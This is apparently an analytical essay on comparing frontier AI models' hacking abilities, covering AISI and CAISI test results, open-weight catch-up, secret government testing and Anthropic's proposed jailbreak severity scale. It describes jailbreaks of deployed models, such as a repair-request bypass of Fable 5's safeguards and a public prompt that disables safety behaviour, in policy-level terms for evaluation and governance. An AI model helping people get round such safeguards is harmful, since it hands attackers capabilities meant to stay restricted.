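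Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 4.1 points, with a range from 0.8 to 7.5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Mythos Preview built about 31% more exploits. Both scores look low partly because many of the flaws can't be exploited this way. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% could be, which would mean that Mythos Preview managed about 27% of the possible exploits and GPT-5.5 about 21%. Each model worked inside its own company's coding tool, so the test compared the tools as well as the models. The researchers also turned off standard defences. Turning them back on cut success rates substantially, though not to zero.

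After its first report, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

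Epoch AI says Project Glasswing's members received the newer version of Mythos Preview in April. AISI's results, which showed GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview nearly level, were therefore for a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners used. People who called the two models level had read those results correctly, but the version tested was already out of date. Mythos 5 was stronger still.

The table shows the main comparisons. A positive number means Anthropic's model did better. The ranges are based on the simplifying assumption that runs are independent.

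| Test | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's lead in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks | Mythos Preview, early version: 68.6% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% | −3 (−15 to +10) |
| "The Last Ones", first report | Mythos Preview, early version: 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 | +10 (−26 to +44) |
| "The Last Ones", later report | Mythos Preview, newer version: 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | +30 (−12 to +60) |
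| CyberGym | Mythos 5: 83.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | −2 (−4 to +1) |
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 | GPT-5.5: 120 of 898 | +4 (+1 to +7) |

The rival models meet a 5-point equivalence margin only on CyberGym and differ clearly only on ExploitGym. The AISI results alone are compatible with the models having either similar or different abilities.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% range three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range one to five). OpenAI was therefore about four months of ordinary progress behind Anthropic, as a best estimate. The ranges overlap, but Anthropic also did better on ExploitGym and in the later AISI results, and together this evidence makes Anthropic's claim to lead in exploits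 quite convincing.

### Finding flaws

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because the best models were already close to the maximum score on every public test of it that Epoch AI knew of. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic was also giving Glasswing members up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search.

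The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The test was hard because those tools had already checked the code, but the result suggests that older models had been good at finding flaws for some time. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That saves both defenders and attackers a great deal of work, but it is a smaller lead than the one Mythos Preview has in exploiting flaws.

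### Could small models find what Mythos found?

In April, AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security work, published tests of small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had showcased in its Mythos Preview announcement. AISLE gave the models the relevant code. The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that let an outsider take complete control of some machines. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised it, including one that activates only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, one small model worked out the full explanation, while another classed the code as robust.

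AISLE had isolated the faulty function and explained how it fitted into the system, so the models didn't have to search for it. Fort acknowledged that the experiments did not show that open models could find and weaponise the flaw by themselves. The post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* compares the study to asking the models how a lockpick might work without asking them to make one.

AISLE asked small models about one hard step in Mythos's attack on FreeBSD. The attack code was more than 1,000 bytes long, but the flaw let an attacker deliver only about 304 bytes at a time. Mythos split the code over 15 requests. None of the small models proposed that solution, though several suggested others that nobody ran.

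False alarms were a bigger weakness. After a reader raised the issue, AISLE also showed models the repaired FreeBSD code. Of the six it reports on, five flagged the repaired code as still vulnerable at least once, and three did so every time. In a hypothetical program with 20,000 functions, five of them flawed, a model that catches all five but also flags 10% of the safe functions would produce about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one warning in 400 would be real. A high success rate on code already known to be faulty is therefore weak evidence that a model would be useful in a search.

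Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, tested whether models recognise flaws more easily when shown only the relevant code. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models looked for the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in just the function that contained the flaw, with eight runs for each combination of model, flaw and amount of code. With the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. When they saw only the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised at least part of the flaw in all 32 of their runs. A codebase is far larger than a file, so a real search would be harder still.

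Semgrep may have made the search look harder than it was for Mythos. It only asked the models to find the vulnerability, whereas Anthropic let Mythos run programs, test its guesses and rank files by how exposed they were. Semgrep also didn't include Mythos in its experiment. The results show that models find a flaw much more easily when they are given the right function, but they don't measure how far ahead Mythos was.

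In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort later argued that critics were confusing these small experiments with AISLE's real work. AISLE says that it and Anthropic were each credited with three new flaws in one release cycle of FreeBSD, and that in an April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, it was credited with five and Anthropic with one. These are real flaws in well-tested software, and AISLE found its share using a system that combines several models with its own experts' methods. The counts don't show how much effort each company spent, and either may have unpublished findings.

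If AISLE is right, a skilled team with a system for directing the search can match Mythos at finding flaws using ordinary models. Restricting Mythos would do little to stop such a team, but it would do more to stop someone who has no such system and needs the model to do the searching.

### How far behind open-weight models are

How long a control on American models stays useful depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer network attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the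 second comparison weaker because it rests on far fewer tests, and because a model may stall from an inability to plan over a long attack rather than a lack of hacking skill.

Open models were also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model that did somewhat worse. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro many times for the price of one run with any of the others.

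In private tests, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.2 was far behind at building exploits when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Chinese models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8 and awards credit for each stage of an attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The US models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

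Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", while the top US models averaged 28.5 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11, according to CAISI. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so their scores reflect underlying ability rather than what the public could get from them.

The July results fit the pattern from the American comparison, in which rivals catch up at finding flaws well before they catch up at exploiting them. They also support Anthropic's narrower claim about June. If GLM-5.2 could find vulnerabilities about as well as leading US models, Kimi K2.7 could plausibly find the simple ones in Amazon's report.

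A delay of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind only about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If progress has sped up, the same delay means a larger gap in ability.

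AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the Astra models

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. The rest came from the model's general progress. AISI had similarly attributed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 largely to broader gains in coding, reasoning and working independently.

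On 8 December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, the model the government had restricted in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI compared the two models directly, under closely matched conditions. Both used the same tools, with Mythos 5's safeguards off and Kimi as Moonshot had released it, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The test networks were better protected than "The Last Ones". The first had antivirus software on every machine, but none had human defenders.

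Kimi took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither got through the hardest network, Zero Energy. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

These numbers are as small as those from April and, like the GPT-5.5 results, don't prove that the models are equal. For some decisions that doesn't matter much. A few successes are enough to show that Kimi can do the job at all. An attacker who can retry freely has about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if each works 20% of the time, and about 97% if each works 30% of the time. Retrying is riskier on real networks, because a failed attempt may alert someone.

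The ranges measure how well a model can break into a network, but they don't test another ability that made Mythos alarming, which is finding unknown flaws in software that experts have already searched. Kimi K3.1 Pro may match Mythos 5 at breaking into networks but trail it at finding these flaws.

Still, this is much better evidence of underlying parity than anyone had in June. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5's release, within AISI's earlier range of four to seven months, so the open models repeated the spring's jump. Kimi also refused none of AISI's tasks. Someone who wants help with an attack can now get more from Kimi, which is free to download, than from Fable 5 with its safeguards working.

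By then Mythos 5 was no longer the leading model. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models took over the hardest network in every completed run, again with their safeguards off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had held back in June because of its "Mythos-like" ability, never took over that network. GPT-6 Astra went on sale less than three months after Mythos 5, so Anthropic's lead over its closest American rival, at least in attacking networks, was shorter than its lead over open-weight models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will have abilities like those of the best closed models of December 2026.

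## How governments compare models from different firms, and what they cannot learn that way

When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 in June, no government had published a comparison of it with rival models. AISI's comparison of Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in December, five months after Commerce lifted the controls.

Most published government testing comes from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI relies heavily on simulated network attacks and shorter hacking puzzles, and also tries to break companies' safeguards. CAISI runs models through benchmark tasks in several fields and combines the scores statistically. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the exploit-building tasks of ExploitBench and gave it ten attempts at AISI's "The Last Ones" network. Each attempt was limited to 100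 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

Neither body can force a company to hand over a closed model. For an open-weight model they don't need the developer's permission.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the restriction, President Trump signed an order meant to make American testing routine. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process that measures models' advanced cyber abilities and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser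 and others.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, so it can get access before the partners do even in a staged release like Project Glasswing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies reportedly worried that the longer window would delay products or keep them from sharing models with allied governments that do their own testing.

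CAISI, the American body with a published method for comparing firms' models, doesn't make the decision. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which has only a consulting role.

A threshold of this kind doesn't depend on what rivals can do. A model that passes it is covered even if five competitors' models pass too, which is close to the opposing view of how to judge a threat. But if every participating firm takes the same test, officials can also compare the firms. In June they may have had neither a threshold nor a comparison, since Anthropic's models went offline only ten days into the 60-day period.

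### What the process had become by December

Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House disclosed neither the testing metrics nor a start date when it announced on 3 August that its voluntary testing framework was final. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the framework but most open-source developers had not.

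In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. Officials then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

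Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The order bars mandatory licensing, but any company that watched Anthropic refuse a request in June has a strong reason to agree to the next one.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. In November, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The joint study of Kimi K3,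 released in July and updated in August, may be one of the last American comparisons that outsiders can examine.

### A published example: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests by their results, and it kept two of them private. It ran DeepSeek's weights on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings. To check its setup for errors, it first reproduced a score DeepSeek had published.

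CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

In the scoring formula, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Fitting the formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score. Each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. DeepSeek would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of solving a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time.

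DeepSeek's own figures put its model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because the models were close on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but DeepSeek's was well behind on several others. A company can do much to support a case for or against parity by choosing the tests.

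The study provides much less evidence about cyberattacks. Only one of the nine benchmarks covered hacking, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score of 32% on it from a subset of the tasks. Each field also counts equally in the overall score, so a model can make up for weak hacking with strong mathematics.

CAISI isn't a neutral party when it compares American and Chinese firms. When CAISI released its first study of DeepSeek in 2025, Lutnick said it clearly showed that "American AI dominates". Choosing the benchmarks in advance and publishing the settings is a good answer to suspicions of bias, because other testers can repeat much of the work.

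### Choosing the threat and the tasks

To settle a dispute like the one in June, testers would first have to name a specific threat, rather than ask which model is best overall. A criminal looking for an unknown flaw in a bank's software needs different abilities from an intelligence service moving through a power company's network. The choice of threat can decide the result, because rivals have caught up at finding flaws sooner than at exploiting them.

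A comparison also needs tasks that represent the threat. Testers tend to use tasks that a computer can score, such as retrieving a hidden piece of text, but real attacks are messier. In "The Last Ones", for example, the testers give the model initial access to the network and build in a path for the attack. AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered.

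Another weakness of public tasks is that a model may have seen the answers in training. In CAISI's DeepSeek study, Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, but by 16 points on PortBench, a private one that CAISI built. Prior exposure could explain the difference, but so could the tasks themselves, since PortBench requires a model to rewrite programs in another language. The hacking benchmark drew its 285 challenges from a university's cybersecurity platform and wasn't one of the two benchmarks that CAISI had held back.

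Companies can't train their models on tasks they have never seen, which is a good reason for the NSA to classify its benchmark. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing a bad task or a scoring error. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Their checks would take extra time but would catch some mistakes while keeping the questions secret.

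### Getting the right version of each model

A company may give testers a different version of the model from the one it later releases. This can happen innocently, because developers often keep training a model while others test it, as they did during AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview. If one firm supplies an early version and its rival a finished one, the results partly reflect how far along each model was in development. Section 3 of the June order covers models "under development" but doesn't specify which version the government should receive, though the unpublished framework may.

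Evaluators can also have more access to some models than to others. CAISI had the weights for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it could run the model itself. It tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the joint team to a few tests. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench, while the scores for the other models use more tasks and cover more kinds of hacking.

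Testers need to run each model twice, with its safeguards off to check whether the underlying models are equally capable, and with them on to check whether the deployed versions are. Fable 5 would probably have beaten GPT-5.5 at hacking with safeguards off and lost badly with them on.

In the Kimi K3 study, "safeguards off" referred to the American models' system-level safeguards. Switching off the classifiers around a model doesn't undo its training to refuse some requests. With an open-weight model, however, an attacker can retrain the model itself, so a test of the released version may understate what the attacker could get from it.

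### When a refusal looks like inability

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 42 of the other 60, while a rival refuses none and solves 50. If testers count refusals as failures, the rival scores higher, 50% to 42%. If they exclude refusals, the first model scores higher, 70% to 50%. Testers can't tell from either calculation which model is more capable, because they don't know how the first model would have done on the tasks it refused. Its score without safeguards could be anywhere from 42% to 82%.

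*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers struggled to measure Fable 5's abilities in the days before the order. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two sets of scores. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers blocked. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Neither score shows how many of the blocked questions Fable 5 could have answered. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity and biology questions, so the tests revealed almost nothing about the ability that worried officials.

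Testers could also mistakenly credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. In a test of long office-style and technical tasks, Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through, so the testers had to separate out the tasks that Fable 5 had finished alone.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions. A government agency that tests models on classified tasks has the same problem unless it can run the model on its own machines or get the company to waive the rule.

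Even a well-scored test with safeguards on can go out of date, because a company can retune its classifiers at any time. Anthropic did so before Fable 5 returned in July, so the June scores for cyber refusals are for a version it no longer sells.

### Giving each model a fair chance

A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts that testers use to get its best performance. In its DeepSeek study, CAISI gave each model the same agent program and token budgets. This makes the results easier to compare, but it favours models that happen to suit the program and need fewer tokens.

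Suppose, hypothetically, that model A solves 35% of hacking tasks with a million tokens and 40% with ten million, while model B solves 30% and 50%. A tester who stops at a million tokens will report that A is the better hacker, but an attacker who can use ten million will prefer B.

Giving two models the same number of tokens doesn't make their costs equal either. At the prices AISI reported in July, one long attack run with Opus 4.6 cost as much as about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each of those 71 runs had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. A test that allows both models ten attempts doesn't measure what each could do on the same budget.

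Experts can instead tune the setup for each model, or run each model in its maker's own tool, as ExploitGym did. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the score then partly measures the tuning, and a company that fears a restriction has little reason to tune its own model well. The setup can noticeably change the score. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent program and token budget.

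Whatever method testers use, their results establish only a minimum for what a model can do. If a model builds an exploit, testers know it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt. Comparing two models' minimums is even riskier, because a model that scores 50% may still have a higher maximum score than one that scores 60%.

### Setting the margin first, and testing again

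Officials should decide how big a difference matters, known as the equivalence margin, before they see any scores. Otherwise each side will choose the margin that suits its case. In a mild example, CAISI's DeepSeek study compared the costs of GPT-5.4 mini (ability score 749) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) as models of similar ability, but CAISI gave no margin. Given the published uncertainties, and assuming they are independent, DeepSeek's true lead could be anywhere from roughly zero to 105 points. A 105-point lead would raise the odds of solving a task by about 80%. That hardly matters when comparing prices, but it could matter a great deal when judging whether an attacker would bother to switch models.

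Two almost equally capable models may fall on different sides of the NSA's threshold because of chance variation in the test, and only one developer would then face review. A published margin of error would at least let the developers dispute the result.

Testers need to repeat the comparison whenever a model, its safeguards or its competitors change. In May, CAISI estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones overall. An official who applied that figure to hacking in November would have been wrong, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was by then about level with Mythos 5 on AISI's tests. Section 3 of the executive order provides for access before a release but doesn't mention testing afterwards.

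### What a comparison can establish

| Question | What a well-run comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Which model is better? | A ranking on the stated tasks, under the stated conditions |
| Are two models at a similar level? | Whether they differ by less than a margin fixed in advance, on those tasks |
| Does the public get similar help from both? | Yes or no for the tasks tested, until a company changes its safeguards |
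| What is the most a model can do? | Only a minimum, which better elicitation may raise |
| How likely is misuse? | Very little, since it also depends on who the users are and how closely the company watches them |
| Could someone steal the model? | Nothing, because that takes an inspection of the company's security |
| How long will parity last? | Nothing beyond the date of the test, though repeated tests can support a forecast |

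These limits affect both sides of the June dispute. A perfect comparison could have shown whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos 5 at building exploits, but not whether Chinese military intelligence was likely to get hold of Mythos 5, the risk that Lutnick's letter cited. Officials who base a restriction on that kind of risk need evidence about the company, and the company can't address the risk by citing benchmark scores.

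### Would evaluators inside the companies help?

Some of the missing evidence exists only inside the firms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

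OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Embedded staff could solve several of the problems with outside tests. They may be able to confirm that a company released the same version it sent to the government, see how hard its engineers worked to bring out the model's abilities, and learn whether the model scored low because it refused a task. With enough access, they could also examine the company's monitoring and security, which no benchmark measures. Because METR is inside both firms, it could in principle apply the same method to each.

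METR may not be able to publish the comparison, because it needs the same facts about both models and either company could call its own information confidential. METR's agreed scope at OpenAI may also be narrower than its access at Anthropic, in which case the findings would not be comparable. Delay could matter too, because the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A report that OpenAI had held up for a month would have arrived after the dispute was over.

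The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR has access because the companies agreed to it. Neither arrangement covers Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

Outside checks may soon spread to more American firms. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a nonbinding agreement with the administration's AI task force on an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. Unless the auditors agree on common tasks and conditions, officials won't be able to use their reports to compare the six firms' models.

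## Safety rules that measure risk against what competitors already offer

Anthropic used the parity argument in June to contest a single order, but the argument also appears in general safety rules. Under these rules, how seriously a company must take a danger depends partly on what other companies already offer. The clearest case is a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners and published in early July. Developers' own safety policies and the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models include similar comparisons, though the one in the European code works quite differently.

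### How the jailbreak scale works

The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
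- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

Reviewers add the four scores to get a level, unless capability gain is zero. In that case, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or informational. A jailbreak that was posted online, worked on the first try and unlocked hundreds of tasks would still get this rating if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

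The tools that count as already available include vulnerability scanners, fuzzers and public exploit frameworks. In its earlier post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic also counted "other, weaker AI models". A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 for capability gain if it either produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who has to pick out the few correct answers still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

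The total sets the minimum level. Reviewers can assign a higher one, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a database attack that anyone could copy from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

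### One flaw, two dates

Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let outsiders run their own code on affected servers.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model in December 2021 to find the flaw when no other tool or model could. The attacker would have had a way into servers whose owners didn't know they were exposed, so the capability gain is large. Anthropic then imagines someone jailbreaking a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating changes because the available tools have changed.

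This is a sensible way to value the answer, since an attacker gains little from information that every scanner provides, but it is a worse way to judge the model. A model that could have found Log4Shell unaided in 2021 might find the next flaw of that kind today. A present-day model may identify Log4Shell only because its training data described it, which is very little evidence that it could find a new flaw. Both models would score zero for identifying Log4Shell now, although only the first is dangerous.

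### Scoring Amazon's finding

Anthropic did not assign any of the scores below. The first follows fairly directly from its re-tests and published rule. The other three are looser inferences from public descriptions of what Amazon's researchers did.

| Criterion | Evidence | Inferred score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other public models, down to the small Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration | Zero |
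| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but only through requests to repair code | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | The request was an everyday one, but the researchers needed several manual steps to produce test scripts | Middling |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but any programmer might have made the same request | Middling in June, high once the press had described it |

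The zero for capability gain sets the rating at CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores. That is convenient for Anthropic, which told officials in June that the bypass was relatively simple, according to Axios. The company meant this as reassurance, but on its own scale a simple jailbreak is more serious because it is easier to find and use.

The zero also depends on which flaws Amazon chose. If the same repair request had led Fable 5 to reveal a serious flaw that only Mythos could find, the capability gain would have been high, and reviewers could have raised the level further because of the flaw itself. The same technique could therefore be rated CJS-0 or close to critical, depending on the code its discoverer tested. Reviewers could avoid this by first trying each new technique on hard, unpublished flaws, as Mowshowitz proposed for Amazon's.

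The draft's phrase "publicly deployed resources" also leaves unclear whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an available tool. The safety research group FAR.AI noted in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak. If attackers can cheaply get some kind of help from Grok, a reviewer could reasonably say that a Fable 5 jailbreak giving the same help adds nothing. One company's poor safeguards would then lower the official severity of failures at every other company.

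### Criticism and a November proposal

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. A severity score doesn't show whether anyone is using a flaw or what it would expose in a particular organisation. US federal agencies relied on such scores for years to decide what to fix first, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced them with a method that accounts for context. Scoring jailbreaks has the same problem, because tricking a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than tricking a model that can operate a company's live systems, even with the same technique.

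Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being rated would own the scale. That objection is stronger here than for software in general, because Anthropic drafted the rule, and the rule rates the finding that took Anthropic's own model offline as informational. The newsletter would prefer that the work move to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets security standards and is developing its own AI scoring system. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

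Anthropic's accompanying programme for reporting jailbreaks has also drawn criticism. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and report it to other affected companies, which should help reviewers learn whether rivals have the same weakness. But it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* attributes this narrow scope to outside pressure, since the model was suspended over cyber, and recommends a similar channel for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

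A government could run this kind of scale itself. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, appeared four days before the controls were lifted. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and rate it on four axes:

- *Universality* is how many prompts and subjects it works on.
- *Depth* is whether it works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long autonomous task.
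- *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting help is.
- *Diffusion* is how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

This proposal also includes the parity argument, since help that is already available rates low on the third axis, but officials would check the claim about rivals themselves. A score of zero on an axis would not automatically rule out action, so officials could still respond to a broad, widely known jailbreak that had so far produced only ordinary results.

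*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a newer CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's, so capability gain is still a criterion after the July draft. The complaint about ownership still applies because the forum's members make the models.

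### When a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. Most such policies name abilities that would require stronger protection. Several also address the possibility that a company might keep expensive safeguards on a model while a rival sells the same ability without them.

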